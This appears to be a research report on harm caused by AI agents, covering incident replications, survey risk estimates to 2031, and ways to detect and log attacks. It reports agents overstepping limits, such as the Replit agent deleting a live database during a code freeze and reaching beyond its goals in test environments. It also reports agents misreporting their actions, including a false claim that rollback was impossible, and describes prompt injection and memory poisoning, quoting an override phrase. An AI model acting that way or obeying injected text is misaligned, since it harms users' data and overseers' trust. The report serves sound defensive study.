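In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found no attacker in 62 of 72 publicly reported incidents in which an AI agent's action caused real-world harm. They also tested the reported causes in their project, ROGUE-AI, by rebuilding incidents offline and running current models in them.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from the development platform Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to the agent's reply, a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

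Nobody had attacked the agent. The deletion met the broad definition of an operationally consequential incident, because Lemkin had to restore data, but it did not meet the narrow one.

The incident could have several causes. The agent ignored an instruction, it held credentials for the live database, and its development work used the same database as the live site. Each cause needs a different fix. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans.

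### From 253 reports to 108 replications

Wang and colleagues used AI agents for most of the work and had models from different vendors check each other. The agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own account. They confirmed 168 reports and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Seven stayed unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of the two was a headline claim that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

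That left 244 verified incidents, of which 199 qualified for replication. An incident qualified only if the harm came from an action the agent chose, which excluded failures in a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. The researchers sorted the 199 into 38 classes by setting and root cause. They picked the best-documented cases from each class and then added others, which gave 108 replications of 96 incidents.

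A replication gives a model the reported task, in an offline copy of the reported situation. The matched control is the same situation without the suspected cause, which the researchers call the hazard, *H*. If *h* is the harm, the effect of the hazard on a model *M* is

τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)].

The "do" means the researchers insert or remove the hazard themselves, instead of comparing companies that happen to have it with companies that don't. The subtraction excludes any harm the task would have caused without the hazard.

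In the Replit replication, a user reports a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's tests use the production database, and the test setup recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. A script then checks the database for harm, because agents often misreport what they did.

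The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. But GPT-5.6 Luna did no harm in 60 repeated sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did none when they ran in their vendors' own coding products, where both asked for permission because of the freeze. An agent that respects the freeze keeps the records even if the database is shared, but separating the databases is more dependable because it works with any model.

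### How often the models repeated the harm

The researchers ran five models from four vendors, usually three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. Luna had the lowest rate, causing harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 control sessions, a pooled difference of about 17.7 percentage points. These rates don't apply to everyday work, where most tasks contain no such hazard. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications for which it had results, while the other five models ranged from 15% to 35% on the same replications.

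Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. That figure combines several kinds of result:

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Harm with current models, significantly more than in the control | 32 |
| Harm with current models, difference not statistically significant | 23 |
| Harm with current models, no control to compare | 2 |
| Harm only when older or weaker models ran the replication | 23 |
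| Harm after the researchers revised the replication | 16 |
| No harm | 12 |

Without the reruns and revisions, the figure is 57 of 108, or 53%. The revisions only gave the agent more turns, restored a detail from the public record or removed something the record did not contain, and the controls received the same changes. The 23 replications that needed older models mostly matter to firms that still use such models. One of them reproduces an incident in which an agent got the unit wrong and transferred about $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. For most of the 12 failures, the public accounts describe the harmful command but little of the session before it.

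Harm varied much more with the situation than with the model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation, and differences between models explained 2%.

### Harm with and without an attacker

The next table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present, with the number of replications in brackets. The last three columns cover the most important causes and overlap with the first two.

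| Model | No attacker (48) | Attacker (60) | Untrusted text followed as an instruction (43) | Malicious or altered tool or package (13) | High-impact action without a check (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% | 43% |

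Malicious tools and packages caused the most harm, and three of the five models did worse with an attacker than without one. Wang and colleagues emphasise a narrower comparison, in which every model caused more harm in the replications without an attacker than in those built on untrusted text, though for DeepSeek the gap was one percentage point. This comparison doesn't show that attackers are the smaller danger in general.

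The comparison also makes prompt injection look weaker than it is. Twelve replications rebuilt EchoLeak and other published exploits against commercial products, and caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. In 58 of the 166 sessions with logs, the attacker's text never reached the model. A criminal could revise a failed attack and try again.

### Why the agents went ahead

To find out why the agents caused harm without being tricked, the researchers took the replications that each model had failed most often and changed one thing at a time. With no change, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message lowered the rate only to between 67% and 80%. The researchers also tried adding a note after each tool result to name the hazard and its consequence, such as the tests dropping the production database in the Replit case. This cut the rate to 1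 of 40 sessions for Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. A neutral note of the same length left it at 83% or more.

The agents often had the relevant fact but did not act on it. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier tool result showed the hazard. A model that judged the transcripts found no session in which the agent named the hazard in its own text before the harmful step.

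A firm can only write such a warning if it already knows about the hazard, and then it can usually remove the hazard instead. The firm may not have considered what the tests do to the database until an agent runs them. Requiring approval for destructive actions helps more with hazards nobody has noticed. When a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions, the five models caused no harm in 135 sessions. But Luna finished only 7 of its 27 tasks under this rule, and real users, unlike the simulated one, may get tired of reading requests.

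### Whether most incidents really lack an attacker

The finding that 62 of the 72 incidents had no attacker doesn't depend much on how the researchers labelled them. A different model relabelled all 72 without seeing the original labels, and its labels matched the originals on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases. Even if the other six were all attacks mislabelled as accidents, 56 incidents would still have had no attacker.

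Which incidents were included in the 72 matters more. Not all of them happened to companies. In one, an agent deleted a family's photographs while tidying a home computer. At least four others must have taken place in AI vendors' own test environments, because ten of the 72 involved an agent that went beyond its goal, and the whole pool has only six such incidents from other settings.

The Salesloft Drift thefts would not qualify, because the attackers used stolen tokens and no agent chose the harmful action. Even if they qualified, they would count as one incident, however many organisations they affected. The figure therefore covers agents' decisions, and readers can infer little from it about theft from the systems around them.

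Publicity is another source of bias. A company soon notices that its database is gone, and its customers may notice too. Someone who steals data through an assistant tries to leave no sign. Among the 72 incidents, 32 involved lost data and only 10 disclosed data. The published ratio of accidents to attacks is 62 to 10, or 6.2. If an accident is *r* times as likely to become public as an attack, the true ratio is

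6.2 / *r*.

Accidents and attacks would then be equally common if accidents were about six times as likely to come to light. Nobody has measured *r*. It could be large for a quiet theft of documents, but below one for thefts of personal data, because breach-notification laws force companies to disclose many of these, while a firm that restores a deleted folder can keep the deletion to itself. Accidents can also go unnoticed. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who heads an AI security company, warns that a firm without good monitoring may miss what its agents do.

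### What other collections contain

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) report a different balance between attacks and failures without an attacker in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including vulnerability advisories, security researchers' sites, court records and the press, and included 487 records after a person checked each against a source. In 336 of these, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of the 336 involved real harm. Of those 81, 44 were attacks, 34 (42%) were failures without an attacker, and three began as research or as disclosures of a flaw.

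The two collections probably differ partly because of their rules for what to include. The registry has a category for misuse, while ROGUE-AI leaves out agents that work for a malicious owner. They also cover different periods, and the registry runs from 2022 to early September 2026. In ROGUE-AI's pool, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. A collection that gives more weight to recent months will therefore contain a larger share of accidents.

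Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts as rates. One researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm, so the collection would look quite different without that person's work. The records also leave out cases where a safeguard worked, because nobody publishes reports of them.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which an agent harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from incident databases, the press and online forums, then used a language model and a manual review to find 344 cases of damage by agents that concern companies. Because they were looking for this kind of damage, their count can't show how common it is compared with attacks. The numbers are also hard to reconcile, since elsewhere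 the paper describes the same 188 as cases that involved production environments, and the three categories of incident add up to 218.

Cyera's collection is more useful for its individual cases, though some of their causes are disputed. Halamish and Tokarev list a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, in which a coding agent reportedly deleted and recreated part of a live environment. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls. The agent and the access controls may both have been at fault, since an agent can only delete what its access allows. ROGUE-AI's rebuild of the incident doesn't resolve the dispute, because no model repeated the deletion in the cloud version.

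Editors at the AI Incident Database group published reports about the same event. Its entry on Replit, *Incident 1152*, draws on five press articles. An accident that never reaches the press will usually be missing from such a database, unless someone submits it as a variant of a known case. The OECD's monitor collects and classifies news automatically, which gives it wide coverage but lets errors through. Its AI-generated entry on the same event, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), records "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

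### What a firm's plan has to cover

In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing also entered outside organisations' systems. In the main case, about 700 OpenAI agents joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed that month that an autonomous agent system had reached internal datasets and service credentials. A further case, at Australian government health portals, came to light in September. *For the General Counsel*, a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler on the incidents disclosed in July and early August, notes that none of them occurred in ordinary commercial deployment.

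At companies that use agents, 42% of the harmful incidents in one collection and 86% in the other involved no attacker. Neither figure is a good estimate of the true share, but in both collections, a response plan that covers only attacks would miss much of the reported harm. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a flaw in the victim's system. A company that builds its response procedure on that assumption may never start it after an accident like Replit's.

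Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent to remove duplicate suppliers from a test copy of its records, but a wrong setting connects the agent to the live accounting system. The system logs valid deletions by an authorised account, so security staff get no alarm, and the accounts department finds out when it can't make payments. If the plan starts only when there are signs of an intrusion, nobody is assigned to stop the agent, and it may keep deleting records while staff work out who should respond. The plan should therefore also start when records go missing, money goes to the wrong place or internal material appears in public, whatever the suspected cause.

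It also has to involve people who can restore data. In April 2026, according to Halamish and Tokarev, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup, so some recent data was permanently lost. Searching for an intruder would not have recovered that data, but a recent backup that the agent's credentials could not reach would have saved most of it. The same backup would have helped if an attacker had caused the deletion.

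## How likely a firm is to have a consequential incident by 2031

Web searches found no published estimate of the chance that a company has an operationally consequential incident with its AI agents by 2031. In one of the closest forecasts, Aguirre, Gershovich and colleagues (2025) built nine models that break cyberattacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency and success of their attacks, and the harm. These models cover attackers who use AI, whereas the wholesaler wants to know about failures of its own agents. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) covers a firm's own agents, both as targets and as a source of accidents, but it forecasts only 2026 to 2028 and describes trends in words.

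An estimate for 2031 has to start from the annual incident probability, the chance that a firm has at least one incident of the stated severity within a year. Most of the evidence on this probability comes from surveys.

### Survey figures

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that studies cloud and AI security, found that 65% of organisations had had an agent-related incident in the past year. Its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports 47% from a slightly earlier survey. The software company Gravitee (2026) reports 88%. Kroll, a risk consultancy, asked about any kind of AI over a two-year period. Arkose Labs (2026), which sells protection against bots and fraud, asked what firms expected to happen. IBM (2026) sponsored a study that covered only organisations that had suffered a data breach. The highest figure, 98%, is in Economist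 Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026).

| Survey | Result | Event | Period | Sample | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 65% | an AI agent-related incident | past 12 months | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security (agent security) |
| Cloud Security Alliance, September and November 2025 | 47% | a security incident involving an AI agent | past year | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity (agent security) |
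| Gravitee | 88% | an agent-related security or privacy incident, "experienced or suspected" | past 12 months | 750 technology chiefs and vice-presidents | Gravitee (agent management) |
| Kroll, November and December 2025 | 76% | a security incident involving AI applications or models | past two years | 1,000 security decision-makers at firms with revenue of $50 million or more | Kroll (incident response) |
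| Arkose Labs, February 2026 | 97% | *expect* a material security or fraud incident driven by AI agents | next 12 months | 300 enterprise leaders | Arkose Labs (fraud prevention) |
| IBM | over 20% | a breach targeting AI models or applications | March 2025 to February 2026 | 602 organisations, all with a data breach | IBM (security software) |
| Economist Enterprise, December 2025 and January 2026 | 98% | a disruptive agent-related incident | ever | 804 executives at firms that run agents and have revenue of $500 million or more | Rubrik (data recovery) |

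The event descriptions come from the organisations' announcements, which don't reproduce the questions in full.

### Why the figures disagree

Gravitee's 88% includes suspected incidents, and many firms couldn't confirm or rule out their suspicions. Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents* reports that only 26% of leaders in the Arkose survey were very confident they could prove whether an agent had caused an incident. The 97% in the same survey measures worry rather than experience, and may also include worry about outsiders' agents committing fraud on the firm's website, a different problem from failures of the firm's own agents.

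Many of the events were probably mild. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* explains that the Cloud Security Alliance's figures on consequences apply to the organisations that had an incident. Among these, 61% had data exposed, 43% had operations disrupted and 35% lost money. Multiplying each figure by 65% gives the share of all respondents:

- **Data exposure:** 40% a year
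- **Operational disruption:** 28% a year
- **Financial loss:** 23% a year

The three groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added up. Some of these events would not be serious enough to count as consequential incidents. If the wholesaler's agent pastes one supplier's payment terms into an email to another, that is data exposure, but the firm might only have to apologise. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, every incident that respondents reported had a material business impact. That would be surprising among about 270 organisations, unless people forget harmless incidents or count minor effects as material.

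The wording of the question also affects the results. The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys differ by 18 percentage points, and chance explains at most about 6.5 of those points if both samples were random. Token Security's *65 percent of enterprises have already experienced AI agent security incidents* describes the 65% as covering "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", a wider category than agents alone. Firms may also have deployed more agents between the autumn and January.

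Another problem is who answers. Economist Enterprise surveyed only large firms that already run agents, so its 98% doesn't apply to companies in general. People who have dealt with an incident may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about incidents. If they are *r* times as likely to respond, and a share *s* of respondents report an incident, the true share is

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

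With *r* = 2, the 65% becomes 48% and the 47% becomes 31%. Nobody has measured *r* for these surveys.

Every survey in the table had a sponsor that sells security or recovery products and so benefits from a high figure, and Token Security and Zenity helped write the questions. But sponsorship alone doesn't produce a high figure. NeuralTrust also sells agent security, and its report *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) says that only one in five organisations had an agent-related breach, though "breach" is a narrower term than "incident".

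Some errors make the figures too low. In the January survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of organisations had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and nobody would have been watching them for incidents. In the earlier survey, only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

### From one year to several

The formula for repeated hostile documents also works for years. If *p* is now the annual incident probability, and it stays the same in each of *n* independent years, the chance of at least one incident is

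P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Annual probability | Four years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 23% |
| 10% | 34% | 41% |
| 20% | 59% | 67% |
| 47% | 92% | 96% |

Both windows start in January 2027. The four-year window runs to the end of 2030 and the five-year window to the end of 2031, because "by 2031" can be read either way.

The last row takes the lower of the two Cloud Security Alliance figures, 47%, at face value. Telling a board that a serious incident is 96% likely would be a mistake, because the 47% includes minor events and the formula treats every firm as equally exposed.

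### Differences between firms

When some firms face more risk than others, applying the average annual probability to every firm overstates the share that will have an incident over several years, because repeat incidents at high-risk firms don't add to the number of firms affected. Suppose half of all firms have no risk and the other half have a 20% chance of an incident each year. Over five years, 67% of the firms at risk have an incident, which is 34% of all firms. Applying the 10% average to every firm would give 41%.

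In the extreme case, if the same 47% of firms had an incident every year and the rest never had one, the five-year figure would be 47% instead of 96%. Annual surveys of different firms can't distinguish between these cases, so researchers would have to question the same firms every year.

Kroll found that 89% of firms with very low security maturity had an AI-related incident over two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. If each group's risk was constant, that is about 67% and 32% a year. Kroll concludes that good security foundations make firms more resilient. This is plausible, but mature firms may differ in other ways, such as how they use AI. They probably also notice more of their incidents, which would make the real gap wider.

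Survey averages are a poor guide to the wholesaler's risk. Its agent reads mail from strangers and prepares payments, so the wholesaler is more exposed than a firm whose only agent summarises internal meetings. The clerk's check and a fixed list of bank accounts would reduce that risk.

### Shared shocks from a common vendor

A single cause can lead to incidents at many firms. The theft of tokens from Salesloft potentially affected over 700 organisations, and a flaw in a widely used model could affect far more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers.

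A shared vendor makes it hard to estimate *p* from experience. Take 1,000 firms that use the same vendor's agent, each with a 10% chance of an incident a year. If the incidents are independent, about 100 firms have one in a typical year. Now suppose about half of that risk comes from the vendor. Each year there is a 5% chance that a failure at the vendor hits all 1,000 firms, and each firm also has a separate risk of 5.3%. Each firm's total risk is still 10%. But in 19 years out of 20, only about 53 firms have an incident, and in the other year all 1,000 do.

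A survey in a year when the vendor doesn't fail would give an annual probability of 5.3%, which implies 24% over five years. The true five-year probability is 41%. Even five years of surveys would probably not correct the error, because there is a 77% chance that the vendor doesn't fail in that time.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, analyses the same problem mathematically. In its model, a common foundation model creates a risk that doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows, so an insurer couldn't remove it by covering more firms. Attackers may also prefer to target a shared model, because the potential gain rises with the number of users while the cost of the attack stays the same. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are only illustrative, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

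### Growing adoption and better defences

The annual probability is unlikely to stay constant until 2031. If *p*₁ is the probability in the first year, *p*₂ in the second and so on, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If a firm's annual risk of a consequential incident starts at 10% and grows by a quarter each year, its chance of having at least one over five years is 60%. If the annual risk falls by a fifth each year instead, the chance is 29%.

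Evidence on whether the risk is rising is mixed. IBM (2025) found that 13% of organisations in its study had a breach of AI models or applications, and a year later the share was over 20%. The share may have risen simply because firms had more AI for attackers to reach. But newer models are much harder to attack with prompt injections.

Better models may not offset growth in use. If the wholesaler goes from two agents to six and each becomes half as likely to cause an incident, its total risk still rises by about half. Better models also do little against stolen tokens or malicious packages.

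### Estimating the annual probability

A firm can't learn much about its risk from its own record, because even with a 20% annual probability of an incident, it has an 80% chance of a year without one. Insurers can estimate older risks, such as fire, by pooling claims from many firms, but they don't yet have comparable loss data for agents. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, and colleagues call the risk largely unpriced. Most of it falls under existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention agents but may cover losses involving them.

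Waiting for claims to accumulate may not solve this. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims involve weaker agents that did different work. They propose that insurers share incident data and use performance tests instead of a long loss history.

Without such data, the annual probability has to be estimated from below and from above. The estimate from below starts with cyber incidents in general:

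*p* ≈ *b* × *s*,

where *b* is the annual chance that a firm has a significant cyber incident of any kind, and *s* is the share of affected firms in which an agent was involved. IBM's 2026 study suggests about 20% for *s*. This is probably too high for agents alone, because the study counted attacks on all AI models and applications. At least these were serious events. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from incidents with prompt injection at $5.89 million.

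The value of *b* depends on a firm's size and industry and on what counts as significant. This calculation assumes 5% to 20%, a judgement rather than a measured rate. Multiplying by 20% gives an annual probability of 1% to 4%. This is a low starting estimate because it leaves out accidents and attacks that aren't data breaches, such as a fraudulent payment, and because IBM's sample includes firms that may have few agents or none.

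The surveys give an upper estimate of the risk. The most useful figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, which found that 23% of respondents a year lost money in an agent-related incident. If firms with losses were twice as likely to respond as other firms, the true share would be 13%.

Kroll reports that AI-related incidents cost 27% of organisations more than $1 million. If this means 27% of all respondents over two years, the annual rate is about 15%. If it means 27% of those that had an incident, the rate is about 11%. Both rates are too high for agents alone, because Kroll included all kinds of AI. But they also exclude losses below $1 million, and a firm like the wholesaler would consider far smaller losses consequential.

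### The IDC and Gartner predictions

The market-research company IDC (2025) predicts that by 2030, up to 20% of the "G1000", a group of very large companies, will have faced lawsuits, substantial fines and dismissals of chief information officers because of poorly governed agents. That is equivalent to a constant risk of at most 4.4% a year over five years. The prediction doesn't cover less severe consequential incidents. The wholesaler, for example, could lose its supplier records for two days without a lawsuit or a dismissal.

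Gartner (2026) predicted in April that 15% of enterprise generative AI applications will have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. It expects 25% to have at least five minor incidents a year by 2028, up from 9%. The risk is higher for a company with several applications than for any one of them. At Gartner's rates, a company with five would have a 14% chance of a major incident in 2025 and a 56% chance in 2029 if incidents were independent. In practice, applications often share a model, a connector or an administrator, so incidents cluster and the company's risk is lower than that. Gartner's announcement doesn't define "major" or explain how it arrived at the figures, which cover generative AI applications in general, many of which aren't agents.

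The growth in Gartner's prediction matters as much as its level. A rise from 3% to 15% in four years is about 50% a year. If a firm's annual probability of a consequential incident grew at that rate from 5% in 2027, it would reach 25% in 2031. The probability of at least one incident over the five years would then be 52%, compared with 23% if the annual probability stayed at 5%.

Gartner (2026) also predicted in March that by 2028 half of all incident-response work will involve custom-built AI applications. That work could come from long investigations at a few firms or short ones at many, so the prediction doesn't show how likely any one firm is to have an incident.

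### A range for each definition

We calculated the following ranges ourselves for a firm that runs agents in production throughout the period. The annual probabilities are averages over that period, and they allow for some growth and for failures at shared vendors.

| Definition | Annual probability | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: an attacker was involved | 2% to 10% | 8% to 34% | 10% to 41% |
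| Broad: any cause | 5% to 20% | 19% to 59% | 23% to 67% |

The bottom of the narrow range assumes that 10% of firms have a significant cyber incident each year and that agents are involved in a fifth of these incidents. The top assumes that 20% of firms have one and that agents are involved in half, which would require the share in IBM's studies to keep rising.

The broad range includes accidents as well as attacks. If accidents make up 60% of incidents, an annual probability of 2% for attacks becomes 5% for all causes. The 60% is between the shares in the two collections of public incidents. The top of the range is 20%, slightly below the Cloud Security Alliance's 23% for financial loss, to allow for some self-selection. It isn't a strict maximum, because an event without a direct financial loss can also count, such as one that forces a firm to notify customers.

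These ranges apply to a firm whose annual probability lies within the stated bounds. The share of all firms with an incident would be lower, because risks differ and some firms have no agents. A firm that strictly limits its agents could fall below the ranges, and one that lets agents pay strangers without review could be above them.

The result depends most on how many of the reported incidents are serious enough to count. The Cloud Security Alliance's January survey gives a five-year probability of over 99% if every reported incident counts and 73% if only those with a financial loss do. If firms with losses were also twice as likely to answer the survey, the 73% would fall to 50%. The choice of period matters less: using four years instead of five lowers one estimate from 41% to 34%.

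## Finding out what happened: detection, logs and tracing the entry point

Incidents involving AI agents often set off none of a firm's existing alarms, because security software usually looks for failed logins, malware and connections to suspicious addresses. When a thief's email leads to a payment at the wholesaler, the two agents use their own valid credentials, call approved tools and reach the bank by the usual network route, so every system involved records a normal event.

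### What changes during an attack

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested whether software can recognise an attacked session from its tool calls. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors given only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, scored about 0.64. The best detector with access to the text of the calls and responses scored 0.975. Most of the attacks changed the contents of the calls but barely changed which tools were called.

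The higher score may overstate how well the detectors work. The harmless sessions came from eight models and the attacked ones from a single model, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's style. Scores also rise when a detector is tested on tasks it was trained on. The metadata score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 that way, so a firm buying a detector should ask whether it was tested on new tasks.

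Attacks that change only the input to a tool, such as the account number in an otherwise normal payment request, are the hardest to detect. One of Zavrak's neural networks detected 87% of the sessions in which the attacker had changed both inputs and responses, but only 37% of the 57 sessions in which the attacker had changed inputs alone.

### Signals that can work

Since single events look normal, a detector has to compare them with the task and with the agent's past behaviour. Four signals are worth watching for:

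- a sequence of tool calls that doesn't fit the task, such as an email assistant that forwards a message and then deletes it
- a new destination, such as a bank account or email address that the firm has never used for this supplier
- an unusual memory write, such as a note about bank details from a task that only involved reading mail
- an action that the user's request doesn't call for

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these. The system learns from an agent's earlier legitimate runs. A classifier first examines the sequence of tool calls and the origin of each value in them. If the result is unclear, the system checks sensitive values against a list of known values from trusted sources. A language model decides the remaining 3.1% of cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

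Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request catches attacks that a list of approved recipients would miss. In one test, a user asks an assistant to delete a calendar event, and a prompt injection makes it email a regular contact instead. The list would allow the email because the contact is on it, but the comparison catches it because the user never asked for an email.

This works less well when the request is open-ended. The wholesaler's agent has a standing task to process whatever suppliers send, so most of the details in its actions properly come from outside mail. When Sequeira and colleagues tested their system on tasks it hadn't trained on, many of which also left such details to outside content, this problem led it to block more than a third of legitimate runs. The system also covers only tool calls, so it would not have caught EchoLeak, where the data left through the assistant's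 answer.

One obvious sign of poisoned memory is an agent that reads its memory and then sends something out. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found this pattern in all 289 successful attacks in which the agent had to fetch the planted text with a logged tool call. But legitimate work produces the same pattern whenever an agent looks up an address and writes to it. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong has since withdrawn that advice. Checking only the recipient flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts, and combining the two checks still flagged 45%. A rule about destinations should therefore check whether an address is new for a particular supplier, not just whether it is outside the company.

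A firm can also inspect memories as the agent writes them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends this because poisoned entries often look like ordinary facts and contain no command for a filter to find. It suggests checking each entry against what the agent may store, which actions it may take and which addresses it may contact. In *MEMSAD* (2026), a language model caught every poisoned entry in one test set, but those entries contained obvious commands such as "override all safety checks", and it might have missed milder wording. Pulipaka and colleagues tested detectors that read the model's internal activity. These scored above 0.95 on Zavrak's scale after training on only 125 documents, but a firm that rents its model from a vendor usually can't see that activity.

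Simple checks can raise very few false alarms if they look for something narrow. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) checked whether each tool result had a form that the tool could return. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context. It would probably miss a forged invoice, which has the same form as a real one.

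| Detector | What it checks | Attacks or faults caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, main dataset | text of tool calls and responses | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, second dataset | the same | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Sequeira and colleagues, own benchmark | tool sequence, origin of values, fit with the request | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Sequeira and colleagues, unfamiliar tasks | the same | 90.9% | 35.6% |
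| Leong | memory read followed by sending | all 289, if the log includes the read | 24.7% to 57.6%, depending on the model |
| Dubey | form of tool results | 46% | 0% |

The Zavrak rows give results for XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees. All these figures come from benchmarks, not from a company's live traffic.

### How many alarms are real

Even a low rate of false alarms can swamp the real ones, because most runs are harmless. If a share *a* of runs is under attack, and a detector catches a share *d* of the attacks and flags a share *f* of the harmless runs, the share of alarms that are real is

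*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 1,000 runs a month and 10 of them are under attack. At the rates Sequeira and colleagues measured on their own benchmark, staff would get about 45 alarms, 10 of them real. At the rates for unfamiliar tasks, they would get about 360, nine of them real. Leong calculates that, for his memory pattern, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real if 1% of sessions were attacks.

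One clerk can handle 45 alarms a month, but at 360 she would soon start ignoring them. The wholesaler would do better to start with a few rules for events that are rare and costly, such as a changed account number or a payment to an account with no history. It can add a learned detector later and test it on the company's own harmless runs before anyone relies on it.

### What to record beforehand

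A firm may not detect an incident until weeks later, and investigators can then use only what the firm chose to record. A September 2026 scheme by Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, sets out what a report on an agent security incident should contain. The table applies the scheme's main elements to a fraudulent payment at the wholesaler.

| What to record | What it would help the wholesaler find out |
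|---|---|
| The full context and message history | whether the thief's email was in the context when the model requested the payment |
| The model's reasoning text | how the model explained the new account number |
| Memory reads and writes | when a false note appeared and which tasks recalled it |
| Origin and version of outside data | which email, file or web page supplied the number |
| Tools available, and tools used with their inputs and responses | what else the agent could have changed, and whether it did |
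| Identity and token for each call | whether an agent acted as the clerk or under its own identity |
| Delegation chain and messages between agents | whether the number changed before or after the handover |
| Autonomy allowed and autonomy exercised | whether a person approved the payment or could have stopped it |

The context matters most, because it may exist only while the agent is running. If a document store has version numbers and the agent can't write to it, recording the version number is enough. Otherwise, the firm needs a full copy.

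A log of tool calls alone can miss memory reads. At the wholesaler, the harness adds a supplier's stored details to the context without a tool call from the model. Leong points out that a log of the agent's calls would then contain no trace of the read, so even a good detector would miss it. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, already has separate record types for retrieval and memory, so the firm can have the harness log these reads too. Snapshots of the memory also help. Yang and colleagues compare snapshots from before and after a session to separate the entries that an attack wrote directly from those the agent copied later.

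Low-level records may also be hard to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log shows a click on some area of a page, when investigators need to know that it clicked the "approve" button. When agents run on several machines, the machines' clocks may not match. If every agent attaches the same task number to its records, investigators can still match the records of a handover between agents.

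The scheme includes the authentication tokens that the agent used. A firm should record an identifier for each token instead of the token itself, because anyone who steals the log could otherwise use the tokens as the Drift attackers did. It should also keep the log where the agent's credentials can't reach it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its own records, and that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme can design an attack that leaves little evidence in those records.

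The scheme is preliminary. It is based on expert judgement and does not settle which elements should be compulsory. A small firm could begin by logging the context, memory writes, tool calls and identities, which would be enough to trace the thief's account number through the wholesaler's system.
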